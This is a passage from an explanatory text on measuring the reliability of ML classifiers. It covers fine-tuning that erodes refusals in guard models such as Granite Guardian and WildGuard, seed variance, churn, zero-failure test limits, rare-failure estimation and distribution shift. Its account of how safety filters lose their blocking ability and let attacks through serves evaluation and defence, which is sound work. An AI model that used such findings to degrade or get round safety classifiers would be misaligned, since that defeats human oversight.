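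IBM's Granite Guardian refused 17 of the 20 prompts (85%) before fine-tuning and none afterwards. The sample is small but enough to rule out luck, because a model that still refused 14% of such prompts would have about a 5% chance of refusing none out of 20.

What the model lost is less clear. The fine-tuned Granite Guardian did not comply with any of the prompts either. All 20 outputs were ambiguous, a category Hossain and colleagues describe as off-topic and incoherent. Fine-tuning on Alpaca trains a model to answer instructions, and the dataset contains no examples of labelling a request as harmful or harmless. The model may have stopped answering with a label but kept some ability to tell the two kinds of request apart.

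Results for the other two models suggest that the keyword score is a poor measure of a guard model. Meta's LlamaGuard gave 18 ambiguous outputs out of 20 before fine-tuning, and its refusals rose from one to three afterwards. A classifier built to output a label is unlikely to word its answer as a refusal. The test also contained no harmless requests, so a guard that blocked everything would have scored 100%.

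Hossain and colleagues also examined the networks' activations (the numbers each layer produces). In Granite Guardian's last layer, the distance between the average activations for harmful and for harmless prompts fell from 12.19 to 0.00. They conclude that the boundary between the two classes had disappeared. But their measures of similarity to the original model were also exactly 0.00. Activations that were all zeros, perhaps because of a numerical fault, would give the same figures, and they do not discuss that possibility.

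WildGuard, the third model, went from seven refusals to one, while a measure of how well its activations separated harmful from harmless prompts rose slightly, from 0.97 to 1.01. Its outputs seem to have changed more than its ability to tell the two kinds of prompt apart. Similarly, *DataShield* (2026) reports that general language models could still identify harmful prompts after fine-tuning on harmless data but complied with more of them.

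A guard model that has lost its answer format protects users no better than one that can no longer tell harmful requests from harmless ones, but it may be much easier to repair. A developer will probably notice the lost format within minutes, and may be able to work around it by comparing the probabilities that the model gives to its two labels. If those probabilities no longer differ between harmful and harmless requests, the model needs retraining.

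The content of the new data seems to do more damage than the process of fine-tuning itself. In *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned a small Llama language model on harmless questions with human-written answers, and it became much more willing to help with harmful requests. Its willingness rose far less when they used the same questions with the model's own answers. This fits the formula at the start of the section, because a model's own answers leave little to correct, which keeps ∇L small.

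To prevent the damage, Hossain and colleagues put some of the old behaviour back into the loss. During fine-tuning they ran a set of 80 prompts, half of them harmful, through both the original model and the current one, and penalised any difference:

total loss = task loss + λ Σ ‖F ⊙ U(h(x) − h₀(x))‖².

Here h₀ and h are the activations of the original and the current model, and the sum runs over several layers. U keeps mainly the directions in which harmful and harmless prompts differ, and F gives more weight to the more active ones. The penalty strength λ rises when the new task and the penalty pull the model's weights in opposite directions.

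With this penalty, Granite Guardian refused 15 of the 20 prompts after fine-tuning and complied with one. WildGuard refused only four, against seven originally. A larger test gave WildGuard a better result. On four public collections of harmful prompts, attacks succeeded 9.2% of the time against the original model, 17.1% after ordinary fine-tuning and 3.6% with the penalty. (LlamaGuard judged which attacks had succeeded, so these figures inherit its mistakes.)

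### Bad luck in fine-tuning

Fine-tuning the same model on the same data can give quite different results each time. Fraser and colleagues fine-tuned five copies for each combination of model and dataset, changing only the random seed, and tested each copy on 440 unsafe requests. In the combination with the widest gap, one copy fulfilled 73% of the requests and another 82%, a difference of about 40 requests. Some of that difference arose because the models chose their words partly at random. Fine-tuning made the models more harmful in every combination, so the direction of the effect is not in doubt, but a single run gives only a rough idea of its size.

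The spread can be larger in classifiers. Gong, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Persuasion Index*, fine-tuned the language model RoBERTa with ten seeds to predict which arguments people find persuasive. On one dataset, its accuracy averaged 69.7%, with a standard deviation of 13.9 points. On another, accuracy was stable and close to chance (51.0%, with a standard deviation of 2.2 points), but the share of persuasive arguments that the classifier recognised had a standard deviation of 25.6 points. Some copies labelled most arguments persuasive and others labelled few, although their accuracy hardly differed. Gong and colleagues used RoBERTa only as a baseline and did not search for good training settings, so a careful developer would probably see less variation.

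Careful settings do not remove this variation. Zhou, Savova and Wang (2025), in *Assessing the Macro and Micro Effects of Random Seeds*, used published settings for the larger RoBERTa model and ran five seeds on each of 13 tasks. The standard deviation of accuracy was 0.07 points on a task with a lot of training data and 18 points on one with little, although the amount of data was only weakly related to the spread overall. On a set of yes-or-no questions, accuracy varied by 0.24 points, but two copies trained with different seeds typically gave different answers to about 5% of the questions.

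Some of the widest spreads between runs come from runs that never learned the task. Mosbach, Andriushchenko and Klakow (2020), in *On the Stability of Fine-tuning BERT*, count a run as failed if its final accuracy is no better than always choosing the most common class. They tested two explanations that many researchers gave for these failures at the time, small datasets and catastrophic forgetting, in which a network loses an old ability while it learns a new one.

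The failed runs had not learned anything new that could displace the old, so forgetting did not explain their failure. Their training loss stayed near ln 2, the loss of a model that gives each of two classes a probability of one half. To test the effect of small datasets, the researchers cut three datasets to 1,000 examples each. Many more runs failed, but nearly all succeeded when trained for as many steps as on the full data. The failures came from training for too few steps, which happens with small datasets because people usually train for a fixed number of passes over the data.

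What went wrong in the failed runs was that the gradients, the signals that tell each weight how to change, almost vanished in the lower layers, so those layers stopped learning. The remedy was to take smaller steps at the start. The standard training algorithm, Adam, includes a correction that multiplies the size of step t by

√(1 − 0.999ᵗ) / (1 − 0.9ᵗ),

which is about 0.32 at the first step and 0.15 at the tenth, and then climbs back towards 1. The usual recipe for fine-tuning BERT left this correction out. Putting it back, or training for longer with a smaller step size, made results much more stable across 25 seeds. Some variation remained among runs that had fitted the training data equally well.

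### Better on average, worse where it matters

A held-out test easily catches a failed run, but it may miss an update that improves the overall score while getting wrong some inputs the classifier used to get right. *Maintaining Stability and Plasticity for Predictive Churn Reduction* (Adam, Haibe-Kains and Goldenberg, 2023) uses the word churn for these negative flips. Other papers, including *Predictive Churn with the Set of Good Models* (2024), count every changed prediction as churn, including improvements. The broader count has the advantage of needing no correct labels.

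Accuracy puts only loose limits on the number of changed predictions. The share of inputs on which the two versions disagree is at least the difference between their error rates and, as *On the Reproducibility of Neural Network Predictions* (2021) proves, at most their sum. The two possibilities described earlier for the April filter, 20 changed labels or 180, are the lower and upper limits.

In practice, the share of inputs on which two versions of a classifier disagree is often much larger than the change in accuracy. Prastalo and Jablonka (2026), in *Reducing cross-sample prediction churn in scientific machine learning*, trained classifiers on nine chemistry datasets and retrained them on fresh random draws from the same training examples. In one dataset, accuracy differed by an average of 1.8 percentage points between two retrainings, while the predicted class changed for 16.1% of molecules.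 Across all nine datasets, that share ranged from 8.0% to 21.8%. The classifiers were small networks trained from scratch on at most a few thousand molecules, so the percentages probably don't apply to fine-tuning a large model.

The following invented results show how an update to the message filter could look like a clear improvement. Both versions classify the same 10,000 messages.

| Type of message | Number | Errors before update | Errors after update |
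|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless | 9,900 | 80 | 40 |
| Scams | 80 | 18 | 8 |
| Threats of violence | 20 | 2 | 10 |
| All | 10,000 | 100 | 58 |

Accuracy rises from 99.00% to 99.42%. The company would also see an improvement if it counted the two kinds of error separately, since false alarms fall from 80 to 40 and missed harmful messages from 20 to 18. But the new filter misses half of the threats of violence, while the old one missed a tenth.

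A regression test is meant to detect this. The term comes from software engineering, where a regression is something that worked before an update and no longer does. The company runs both versions on a fixed set of labelled messages and lists the negative flips by type. It holds back the update if results have got worse on any type it considers critical.

Comparing the two versions message by message reveals more about small groups. Suppose the new filter still misses the two threats that the old one missed. Then the update made it miss eight threats that the old one caught, and fixed none. If breaking and fixing were equally likely, all eight changes would be for the worse only once in 256 times. A single broken message would be weak evidence, because changing the seed alone should cause around 50 negative flips in 10,000 messages. The company can measure this background level by fine-tuning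 the old filter twice on the same data with different seeds and comparing the results.

WildGuard provides a real but uncertain example. The penalty cut successful attacks from 9.2% to 3.6% overall, but raised them from 0% to 10% in the physical harm category. Hossain and colleagues attribute the increase to their 80 prompts, which they say included too few about physical harm for the penalty to work there. That is plausible, but the category seems to have contained only about ten prompts, so the whole increase may come from one prompt. With 22 categories, one such change could easily be chance.

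If we could predict which answers an update is likely to break, we would not have to label them all. Sheng and Lu (2026), in *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*, looked for warning signs in updates to public language models, including Llama, Qwen and Gemma. Every update raised average accuracy but also broke some answers. On one set of programming tasks, each older model had solved between 121 and 296 tasks, and its successor failed 17 to 40 of those.

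For multiple-choice questions, the best warning sign was low confidence from the new model. When the researchers knew that the old answer was right, this sign ranked a broken answer as riskier than an unbroken one 82–85% of the time on the larger question set. A company using the model would not normally know this, and without that knowledge the figure fell to 59–63%, not far above the 50% expected by chance. Other signs worked better for programming and hard mathematics. Sheng and Lu also tried sending the riskiest 10% of requests back to the old model. This repaired some broken answers but lost some of the new model's improvements, and only one of the three cases they discuss showed a clear net gain, of 1.8 points.

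Developers can also build the requirement into training. *Satisfying Real-world Goals with Dataset Constraints* (2016) describes a way to train a replacement classifier to make as few errors as possible under two constraints. The replacement must find at least as large a share of the positive cases as the current classifier, and it can change only a limited number of the current classifier's predictions (the churn). On the data used for the constraints, the method met its target for positive cases and was more accurate than a simpler method at every level of churn. A constraint on all harmful messages together would still have allowed the message filter update in the table, so the company would need a separate constraint for threats of violence.

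## How much can tests on held-out data prove?

A test that finds no failures sets an easily calculated upper limit on the failure rate, but does not show that the classifier will never fail in use.

Take an error that the messaging company especially dreads, such as the filter blocking a call for help from someone in danger. The filter made 100 errors on its 10,000 held-out messages, but suppose that none of them was of this kind. Let p be the true rate of such failures among all messages. One random message avoids the failure with probability 1 − p, and n independent messages all avoid it with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% limit is the value of p at which a clean test would have only a 5% chance of happening:

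(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n).

For large n this is close to 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. The 10,000 clean tests therefore put the upper limit on the failure rate at about 3 in 10,000. At a million messages a day, up to 300 calls for help could still be blocked daily. To bring the limit down to one in a million, the company would need about 3 million clean tests. A single failure among them would raise the limit from 3/n to about 4.7/n.

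Only messages relevant to the question count towards n. If the company wants to know what share of violent threats the filter misses, and the test set contains 20 threats, the upper limit on that share is 14% even if the filter catches all 20.

*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, a 2026 paper, applies the formula to public collections of prompts that testers use to provoke harmful outputs. If a model produces no harmful output on 520 prompts, the upper limit on its failure rate is 0.57%. The same result on the largest collection the paper reviews, which has 2,100 prompts, lowers the limit to 0.14%. A model that fails on one prompt in a thousand would pass all 520 prompts 59% of the time.

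The 95% describes how often the method works. If many companies each ran such a test, at most 5% of them would get a limit below their filter's true failure rate. As *Two Conformal Constructions for Adaptive Within-Document AI-Text Screening* (2026) points out for a detector of AI-written text, the formula does not give the probability that this particular failure rate is low. Calculating that probability requires an assumption about the rate, made before testing.

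Littlewood (2000), in *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability*, reports a result of this second kind. A program that has run for some time without failing has only an even chance of running for as long again. In a simple version of the argument, every failure rate from 0 to 1 is equally likely before testing. After n tests without a failure, the chance that the next m uses are also free of failures is (n + 1)/(n + m + 1), which is about one half when m equals n. For the filter, 10,000 tests without a failure give about a 1% chance of handling a day's million messages without blocking a call for help. Someone with good reason to expect a very low failure rate would get a higher figure, but the extra confidence would come from that reason, not the test.

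All these calculations assume that the test messages are drawn independently from the kind of messages the filter will process in use. If the 10,000 messages came from only 500 people, and the filter tended to get all of one person's messages right or all of them wrong, the limit would be nearer 3/500 than 3/10,000. The calculations also assume that the company fixes the number of tests in advance. If it stops testing when the results look good, it needs a different formula.

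Littlewood gives an example from the Sizewell B nuclear power station, where software forms part of the system that protects the reactor. The original requirement was at most one failure in 10,000 demands. Showing this with 99% confidence takes about 46,000 tests without a failure, and engineers eventually ran a test on that scale. But the tests in the original assessment did not represent real demands on the system, so nobody could calculate a failure rate from them. The experts agreed that the evidence as a whole supported only a claim of at most one failure in 1,000 demands, which turned out to be enough for the safety of the plant.

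### Ten good runs

The calculations so far concern one set of weights. To make a claim about the training recipe, the company has to sample training runs, and n in the formula becomes the number of runs. Suppose it trains ten filters with ten random seeds and all ten are good. The limit is 1 − 0.05^(1/10) = 0.26, so up to 26% of runs could still be bad. It takes 59 good runs to get the limit below 5%, and 299 to get it below 1%.

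Testing each of the ten filters on a million messages instead of 10,000 would not lower the 26%, because the company would only be learning more about the same ten filters. The number of messages matters for deciding whether each run is good. A hundred messages would be enough to expose a filter with an 11% failure rate, but ruling out a failure that occurs once in 100,000 messages requires testing every run on about 300,000 messages without a failure.

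Showing with 95% confidence that fewer than 5% of runs fail a check takes 59 runs with no failures, and few training recipes have been tested that much. If all 25 of the BERT models that Sellam and colleagues trained had passed a check, the failure rate could still be as high as 11% at the same confidence level. At four and a half days per run, 59 runs would take almost nine months on their 16 chips. The runs also have to be a fair sample of those the company will make later. Ten runs on one healthy machine are no evidence about hardware faults on other machines, and runs on this month's data are only indirect evidence about next month's filter.

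### When is one recipe better than another?

Average accuracy also depends on both runs and examples. If the company trains R filters and tests them all on the same n messages, the variance of the average is roughly

σ_run²/R + σ_test²/n,

where σ_run is the standard deviation of true accuracy between runs, and σ_test²/n is the noise from the choice of messages. A bigger test set shrinks only the second term. With a single run, the first term stays at its full size however many messages the company labels.

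This matters when people compare recipes. Christodoulou and colleagues looked at medical-imaging papers that claimed to beat an earlier method. In 86% of those on classification, they estimated more than a 5% chance that the supposedly better method was really no better. Their calculation left out the effect of the seed. Sanchez, Macias Gordaliza and Bach Cuadra (2025), in *Accounting for Underspecification in Statistical Claims of Model Superiority*, added it. For two methods A and B that outline organs or tumours in scans, they used

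SE² = SE_test² + δ_A² + δ_B²,

where SE is the standard error of the difference in scores and each δ is the standard deviation between seeds. Their model for classifiers varies the two accuracies in a similar way.

If δ is one percentage point for both methods, the difference between their scores has a standard error of √2, or about 1.4 points, even with an infinitely large test set. A lead must then exceed about 2.3 points (1.645 × 1.4) for the chance of a wrong ranking to fall below 5%. With a one-point lead, the ranking would be wrong about 24% of the time. Real test sets add more noise. In simulations by Sanchez and colleagues, a lead had to exceed three points to be convincing, and even six points was not enough for classifiers tested on fewer than 300 cases.

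The one-point figure is probably too high for large test sets. It comes from studies with test sets of 16 to 188 cases, which found standard deviations of 0.2 to 2.4 points. On sets that small, much of the spread between seeds may be test-set noise, as Jordan found on CIFAR-10. The formula already includes that noise in SE_test. Sanchez and colleagues also expect less variation on larger sets, though perhaps not within subgroups of patients.

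More runs of each recipe lower the 2.3-point minimum in any case, and ten runs of each reduce it to about 0.7 points. A hospital that only wants to choose between two finished classifiers can leave out the δ terms, since it will use only those weights.

### Using the same test set again

The zero-failure formula assumes that the company chose its filter before looking at the test results. Suppose instead that it trains 20 filters, tests them all on the same 10,000 messages and ships one that never blocked a call for help. A filter with a true failure rate of 3 in 10,000 has a 5% chance of showing no failures in the test. If all 20 were this bad and their results were independent, the chance that at least one would show no failures is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%.

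The company can correct for this by dividing the 5% among the 20 filters. The limit becomes ln(20/0.05)/n, or about 6 in 10,000. Trying 20 filters only doubles the limit, because the limit grows with the logarithm of the number of filters.

This correction requires the company to settle on the 20 filters before it sees any results. In practice, engineers look at how one version did and then decide what to change. If all they learn each month is whether the filter passed, the company can still correct for every filter they might have built. There is one possible filter in the first month, two in the second (one if the first passed, another if it failed), four in the third, and so on, which makes 4,095 over a year. Correcting for all of them raises the limit only to about 11 in 10,000. But if the engineers read the misclassified messages and train on them, the test set has become training data,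 and a clean result on it proves almost nothing.

*What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit* (2026) describes a related proposal by Arora and Zhang. They estimate how far a model could have overfitted a test set by measuring how much information it takes to describe the model to a referee. The referee knows the field but nothing that researchers could have learned from the test set. If the description is short, the model can't have overfitted much.

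A company can also divide its allowance for error among repeated decisions to accept or reject an update, as *Which Self-Improvements Should We Trust?* (2026) does. For pass-or-fail tests, that paper's method takes the examples on which the old and new versions differ and checks whether the new version gets more of them right than chance would explain.

This separates the two possible April filters described earlier. Luck alone would produce 20 corrections and no new errors about one time in a million, but it would produce a result at least as good as 100 corrections against 80 new errors about 8% of the time. A company that allows itself a 5% chance of error over 12 monthly decisions can allow about 0.4% for each, so it would accept the first update but not the second.

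Reusing a test set is riskier when developers see detailed scores. Public leaderboards have held up well, possibly because developers respond mainly to clear improvements on the previous best score. *How Reusable Are Benchmarks with Richer Feedback?* (2026) proves that this protection can weaken when a benchmark has several criteria, because there are then many ways to be the best. For part of the range it studies, the harm from reuse grows exponentially with the number of criteria. A company that scores its filter separately on scams, threats and false alarms learns more from each test, but its test set becomes unreliable after fewer uses.

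In practice, reusing test sets has often done less harm than the theory allows. Recht and colleagues built new test sets for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet by closely following the original collection methods. Accuracy fell by 3–15% on CIFAR-10 and 11–14% on ImageNet. According to *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set* (2026), most of this drop came from differences between the old and new images rather than years of reuse. Models that did better on the old images mostly did better on the new ones too. This is reassuring for comparisons of overall accuracy, which rest on hundreds or thousands of errors, but much less so for a claim of zero failures, where one message that the engineers have already seen and fixed can change the result.

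Test messages that also appear in the training data can make an ordinary error rate look too low. They also reduce the effective n without anyone noticing. If 9,000 of the 10,000 test messages are copies of training messages, the company would report a limit of 3 in 10,000 when it had only shown a limit of 3 in 1,000.

### One failure in a billion hours

Some systems need failure rates far below those discussed so far. Littlewood cites a requirement of 10⁻⁹ failures per flight hour for aircraft flight control. Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* that no realistic amount of testing can show that software meets such a requirement.

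Their main example is a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour mission. If failures occur at a constant rate, the average time to a failure is

10 / −ln(1 − 10⁻⁹) ≈ 10¹⁰ hours,

which is more than a million years. Running several copies at once shortens the wait in proportion, but even with 10,000 copies the first failure would take 114 years on average.

One failure would also be weak evidence. Butler and Finelli calculate that a test that stops at the first failure and wrongly rejects a good system 5% of the time would accept a system ten times worse more than half the time. Waiting for three failures reduces that chance to about 1% but raises the expected test time to 342 years.

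The calculation treats the software as a black box with a constant chance of failure per input, and assumes that a test takes as long as real use. Butler and Finelli note an exception for slow systems that engineers can test quickly. If a system receives one input a day and each test takes a tenth of a second, the expected testing time falls to 1.3 years.

Modern classifiers partly fit this exception, because chips can run them much faster than real time. At ten inputs a second, Butler and Finelli's system would need about 10¹⁵ tests without a failure for a 95% confidence limit. A hundred thousand chips, each classifying 1,000 inputs a second, could run these tests in about four months. But someone would also have to supply 10¹⁵ realistic inputs with correct labels. Butler and Finelli note that checking an answer often takes longer than producing it, and for a classifier, checking is now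 probably the harder obstacle.

They also reject two ways around the problem. One is to record how the failure rate falls as programmers fix bugs, and extrapolate. In one program, the failure rate per input fell from 0.98 after the first fix to 0.0008 after the sixth. If the trend continued, the program would be good enough after 23 fixes, but bugs would by then appear so rarely that finding the 23rd would take 340,000 years. A fix can also introduce a new bug, so Littlewood recommends treating a repaired program as a new one.

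The other idea is to let three separately written programs vote. If each fails on one input in a million and their failures are independent, two of them fail together on only about three inputs in a trillion. Knight and Leveson ran 27 versions of a program on a million inputs, and the versions failed together far more often than they would have if their failures were independent. Measuring the rate of shared failures directly would take as much testing as the original problem.

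Classifiers trained with different seeds often make the same errors. Two copies of the message filter, each making 100 errors, would share around 50 of them, whereas they would share only about one if their errors were independent.

Littlewood adds that these arguments limit what engineers can show before a system goes into use, not how reliable the system can be. Some aircraft software has an excellent record, but nobody could have demonstrated its reliability by testing beforehand.

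### Estimating failures too rare to count

In direct sampling, nearly all tests use inputs that the classifier handles correctly. Several newer methods are designed to get more information from each test, but they give estimates instead of guaranteed limits, and each relies on an assumption that simply counting errors does not require.

Importance sampling tests the inputs most likely to cause a failure, then corrects for having chosen them. Suppose the filter fails only on messages with a certain slang word, which appears in one message in 100,000. The company draws 10,000 messages from a special sample in which half contain the word, and the filter fails on 1,000 of them. Each failure is 50,000 times more common in this sample than in real traffic, so the company divides the 10% failure rate by 50,000 and gets two in a million. In general,

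P(failure) = average over x drawn from q of [p(x)/q(x)] × fail(x),

where p(x) is the probability of input x in real use, q(x) is its probability in the special sample, and fail(x) is 1 for a failure and 0 otherwise.

The average is correct in the long run if q can produce every kind of failure. But a sample of practical size will probably miss a kind of failure that q rarely produces, and the estimate will then be too low. The company in the example had to know about the slang word.

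Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, compared such methods on three small language models, with one, two and four layers, given random strings of tokens (words or pieces of words). Each method had to estimate how often a model would rank one chosen token as the most likely to come next. The true probabilities, which the researchers found using about 4.3 billion samples, lay between one in a billion and one in 100,000. Each method could run the model only 65,536 times, too few for direct sampling to find most of these events even once.

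One importance-sampling method uses gradients to find the input tokens that push the model towards the rare output, and samples those tokens more often. Another changes one token at a time in a random walk that favours inputs close to producing the rare output, so it can also find tokens that matter only in combination. The first method did better on the smaller models and the second on the larger ones.

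Wu and Hilton also tried activation extrapolation, which does not require finding a failing input. Their best version records the values entering the model's last layer for n ordinary inputs. It splits each record into two parts and combines every first part with every second part, which produces n² artificial records, or about 4.3 billion from 65,536 inputs. The estimate is the share of these artificial records that would produce the rare output.

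The recombination is valid only if the two parts are independent. The split guarantees only that they are uncorrelated, and uncorrelated quantities can still take extreme values together. In the contest, activation extrapolation did better than direct sampling but worse than both kinds of importance sampling. Wu and Hilton still consider it promising, because importance sampling fails whenever the search doesn't find a failing input. Deliberately planted faults can escape efficient testing of any of these kinds.

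### Forecasting from near misses

A filter can label a message correctly and still come close to an error, for example by giving a threat a 40% probability of being harmless. A count of errors leaves out these near misses, but Jones and colleagues use such probabilities to forecast failures that have not yet happened.

They measure the probability p that each test query produces the unwanted behaviour, and convert it to a score, ψ = −log(−log p). They take the ten highest scores and fit a straight line,

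log(1/n) = aψ + b,

where 1/n is the share of queries that score at least ψ. Extending the line gives the score to expect from the worst query in a much larger set.

Suppose the filter is tested on 1,000 threats and none get through. The one that comes closest has a 10% probability of being labelled harmless, which is a score of −0.83. A threat gets through when this probability passes 50%, a score of 0.37, so the highest score would have to rise by 1.2. If the fitted line rises by 0.6 for every tenfold increase in the number of threats, that takes two such increases, from 1,000 threats to 100,000. The company should then expect about one threat in 100,000 to get through.

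Jones and colleagues used only 900 queries to forecast how likely the worst of 90,000 queries was to draw harmful information out of a language model, and 86% of their forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. In a test closer to classification, a model chose between two actions, one of them undesirable, under many different sets of instructions. The researchers forecast how often the undesirable action would be the more likely choice, using test sets in which it never was. These forecasts were wrong by a factor of about 11 on average, while a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores was wrong by a factor of more than 10,000.

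The forecast mainly assumes that the line stays straight beyond the test data. With only ten points, one unusual query can tilt the line. The forecast also assumes that queries in use come from the same distribution as the test queries, so it does not cover a sender who keeps rewording a threat until it gets through.

### Splitting a rare event into likelier steps

An event with a probability of one in 100,000 is hard to observe directly, but it may be the last of five steps that each have a probability of one in ten. Splitting methods use this identity:

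P(s ≥ L₅) = P(s ≥ L₁) × P(s ≥ L₂ | s ≥ L₁) × … × P(s ≥ L₅ | s ≥ L₄),

where s measures how close an input is to failure and L₅ is the point at which it fails. The method draws a large sample, keeps the tenth that came closest to failure, makes copies of these and changes the copies slightly at random. It throws away any change that would take a copy back below the current level. It then keeps the closest tenth of the new sample, and repeats until it reaches failures.

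Wang, Dong and colleagues (2026) calculate in *SCARCE* that direct sampling needs about 10 million samples to estimate a probability of one in 100,000 to within 10%. Splitting needs about 100,000 samples, but choosing s is hard. Wang and colleagues train a second network to separate known failures from ordinary inputs, then use a new input's closeness to the known failures as s.

One test of the new method used a classifier of handwritten digits and slightly altered images. Direct sampling put the average failure rate at 0.403%. The new method's estimates were between 0.402% and 0.403%, while an older splitting method gave 0.96%. The new method was clearly more accurate than the older one, but the company would not need it at a failure rate of 0.4%, since about 25,000 direct samples would give an estimate to within 10% of the true rate.

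Wang and colleagues also prove that, with 95% confidence, their estimate is at most 20 times the true failure rate. For safety, an owner usually worries more that the true rate is far above the estimate, which this guarantee does not rule out.

*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) applied splitting to Wu and Hilton's contest. Text is difficult to change slightly, because replacing even one word can be a large change, so they changed the numbers just before the model's last layer instead. For s, they used the gap between the rare token's score and the highest score of any other token.

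Importance sampling often returned an estimate of zero for the rarest events, and activation extrapolation tended to overestimate them. When the researchers penalised overestimates and underestimates about equally, splitting was the best method on the one-layer and four-layer models and nearly tied for best on the two-layer model. When they penalised underestimates much more heavily, activation extrapolation did better than splitting because it tended to overestimate. A company that is mainly worried about missing a danger might reasonably prefer activation extrapolation.

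Parulekar and Liu had to assume a mathematical form for the distribution of the internal numbers, and some of their worst underestimates occurred because that form fit the tails poorly. Some of the internal states the method visits may also not correspond to any possible text. The true values in the contest are uncertain too, because an event with a probability of one in a billion occurs only about four times in 4.3 billion samples.

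### Amplifying what fine-tuning suppressed

Fine-tuning can make a failure so rare that the developer cannot measure whether the fine-tuning worked. Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz (2026), in *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs*, measure the failure rate by partly undoing the fine-tuning. Their main example is Qwen3-8B, a language model they fine-tuned to write code that compares passwords safely. It fails if it writes an ordinary comparison, whose running time can reveal information about the password. In 2,000 attempts, typically neither the original nor the fine-tuned model fails, so a test of that size cannot show which is safer.

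The method needs both models. At each step of writing, it compares the probabilities that the original model M and the fine-tuned model N give to every possible next token u, and forms a new model with

p_α(u) ∝ p_M(u) × [p_M(u)/p_N(u)]^α.

Setting α to −1 gives the fine-tuned model, and 0 gives the original. Positive values amplify the difference between them in the unsafe direction, so failures become common.

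The next step is to choose a good value of α. If α is too small, there are few failures to count, and if it is too large, nearly every output fails and the failure rate no longer shows how failures depend on α. Reichherzer and colleagues choose a value by measuring how far the amplified model's outputs have moved from the original's, which requires no labels. In the password example, they chose 4.5.

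They then label 1,024 outputs at that value. In the example, 124 of them failed, a rate of 12%. The probabilities of the failing outputs also show how quickly the failure rate changes with α, so one labelled batch provides both a point and a slope. If s is the slope of the logarithm of the failure rate, the estimate for the fine-tuned model is

0.12 × e^(−5.5s),

since α has to go down by 5.5, from 4.5 to −1. A slope of 1.5, for instance, would give about three failures in 100,000.

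Reichherzer and colleagues checked 41 such estimates against direct counts, and 37 were within a factor of three. The method worked for rates down to about 10⁻⁵, where direct counting can take hundreds of thousands of labelled outputs. It also needed about 1,700 to 2,600 unlabelled outputs per case, which are much easier to obtain.

The estimate relies on the logarithm of the failure rate following a straight line all the way from the amplified model to the real one. On one programming task it did not, and the estimate was 12% of the true rate. On another, the estimate was five times too high. The researchers also applied importance sampling, which doesn't require a straight line, to the same labelled outputs. It was usually accurate when the amplified model produced the same kinds of failure as the real one. On one task the amplified model produced none of the real model's kinds of failure,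 and importance sampling gave an estimate about 77 times too low, while the straight-line estimate was off by only 31%.

All the experiments used one language model, fixed prompts and short pieces of code. They estimate how often a model fails when it answers the same prompt repeatedly. A message filter that always picks its most probable label gives the same message the same label every time, so its failure rate depends on which messages people send. The method could be more useful for a guard model that writes out its reasoning before giving a verdict, provided the developer has kept the version from before fine-tuning.

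## How can reliability be measured when the inputs change?

When traffic changes, how much a held-out score is still worth depends on what changed. Let x be a message and y its correct label. The probability of meeting a message with that label splits up in two ways:

P(x, y) = P(x) × P(y | x) = P(y) × P(x | y).

P(x) is how common the message is, and P(y | x) is the chance that y is the right label for it. P(y) is how common the class is, and P(x | y) is how common the message is within its class.

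In covariate shift, P(x) changes but P(y | x) stays the same. Suppose 9,000 of the company's 10,000 test messages are in English, with 45 errors, and 1,000 are in Spanish, with 55. The failure rates are 0.5% and 5.5%. If Spanish grows to half of the traffic, the overall rate rises from 1% to 3%. The company can calculate this by reweighting the two failure rates, without labelling any new messages, as long as the new Spanish messages resemble the old ones. If the growth is in Portuguese and the test set has no Portuguese, the company can't estimate the new overall rate this way.

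In label shift, the share of each class, P(y), changes, but the mix of messages within each class does not. Suppose the filter misses 20 of the 100 harmful test messages and wrongly blocks 80 of the 9,900 harmless ones. If harmful messages grow from 1% to 10% of traffic, the failure rate becomes 0.1 × 20% + 0.9 × 0.81%, or about 2.7%. The company can estimate the new share of harmful messages from the filter's output, because the share of messages it flags would rise from 1.6% to 8.7%.

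In concept shift, P(y | x) changes. For example, a harmless emoji becomes code for a drug sale, or the company decides that some insults now count as harmful. The same messages may keep arriving in the same proportions. *Audited Conformal Prediction for Classification under Unknown Distribution Shift* (2026) gives an extreme example in which random errors corrupt the labels while the input distribution stays the same. The classifier's failure rate rises, but monitoring the inputs alone can't detect the increase.

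Many real shifts involve a shortcut, such as the filter's reliance on links. *Understanding and Testing Generalization of Deep Networks on Out-of-Distribution Data* (2021) uses hair colour to describe two ways a shortcut can fail. A classifier trained only on people with black hair became less confident about people with grey hair. Another, trained on data where hair colour was correlated with gender, gave the opposite answers when the test data reversed the correlation. Threats without links would resemble the first case. The second would occur if links became common in harmless messages and rare in threats, and it would do more damage. *Understanding the Failure Modes of Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (Nagarajan, Andreassen and Neyshabur, 2020) shows that training can produce such shortcuts even in easy tasks that a classifier could learn without them.

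### Stress tests

D'Amour and colleagues divide stress tests into stratified, shifted and contrastive tests. A stratified test splits an ordinary labelled test set by some feature and compares the classifier's performance across the groups. With such a test, the company would find that its filter does eleven times worse in Spanish. But somebody has to think of the feature, and the test doesn't measure performance on kinds of messages that are missing from the test set.

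A shifted test measures average performance on a different distribution. The company could collect and label messages from another country, or strip the links from its existing test messages and keep the old labels. Stripping links takes much less work, but people who stop sending links probably change their wording too, so the edited messages may not resemble real ones. The filter could also get worse on one group of messages without a noticeable drop in the average.

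A contrastive test changes something in an input that should not affect the output, then checks whether the output changes. Suppose the two filters from earlier, one relying on wording and the other on links, each catch 80 of the 100 harmful test messages. After the company deletes the links, the wording filter might still catch 78 and the link filter only 10. The company can reuse the original labels, because deleting a link doesn't make a threat harmless. However, a filter that labels everything harmless would also pass, since its output never changes, so the company still needs labelled messages to measure correctness.

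All three can only find problems that the tester thought to look for. Using the ordinary held-out score to predict performance on shifted data would be much more convenient, and for a while it seemed that this often worked.

### Accuracy on the line

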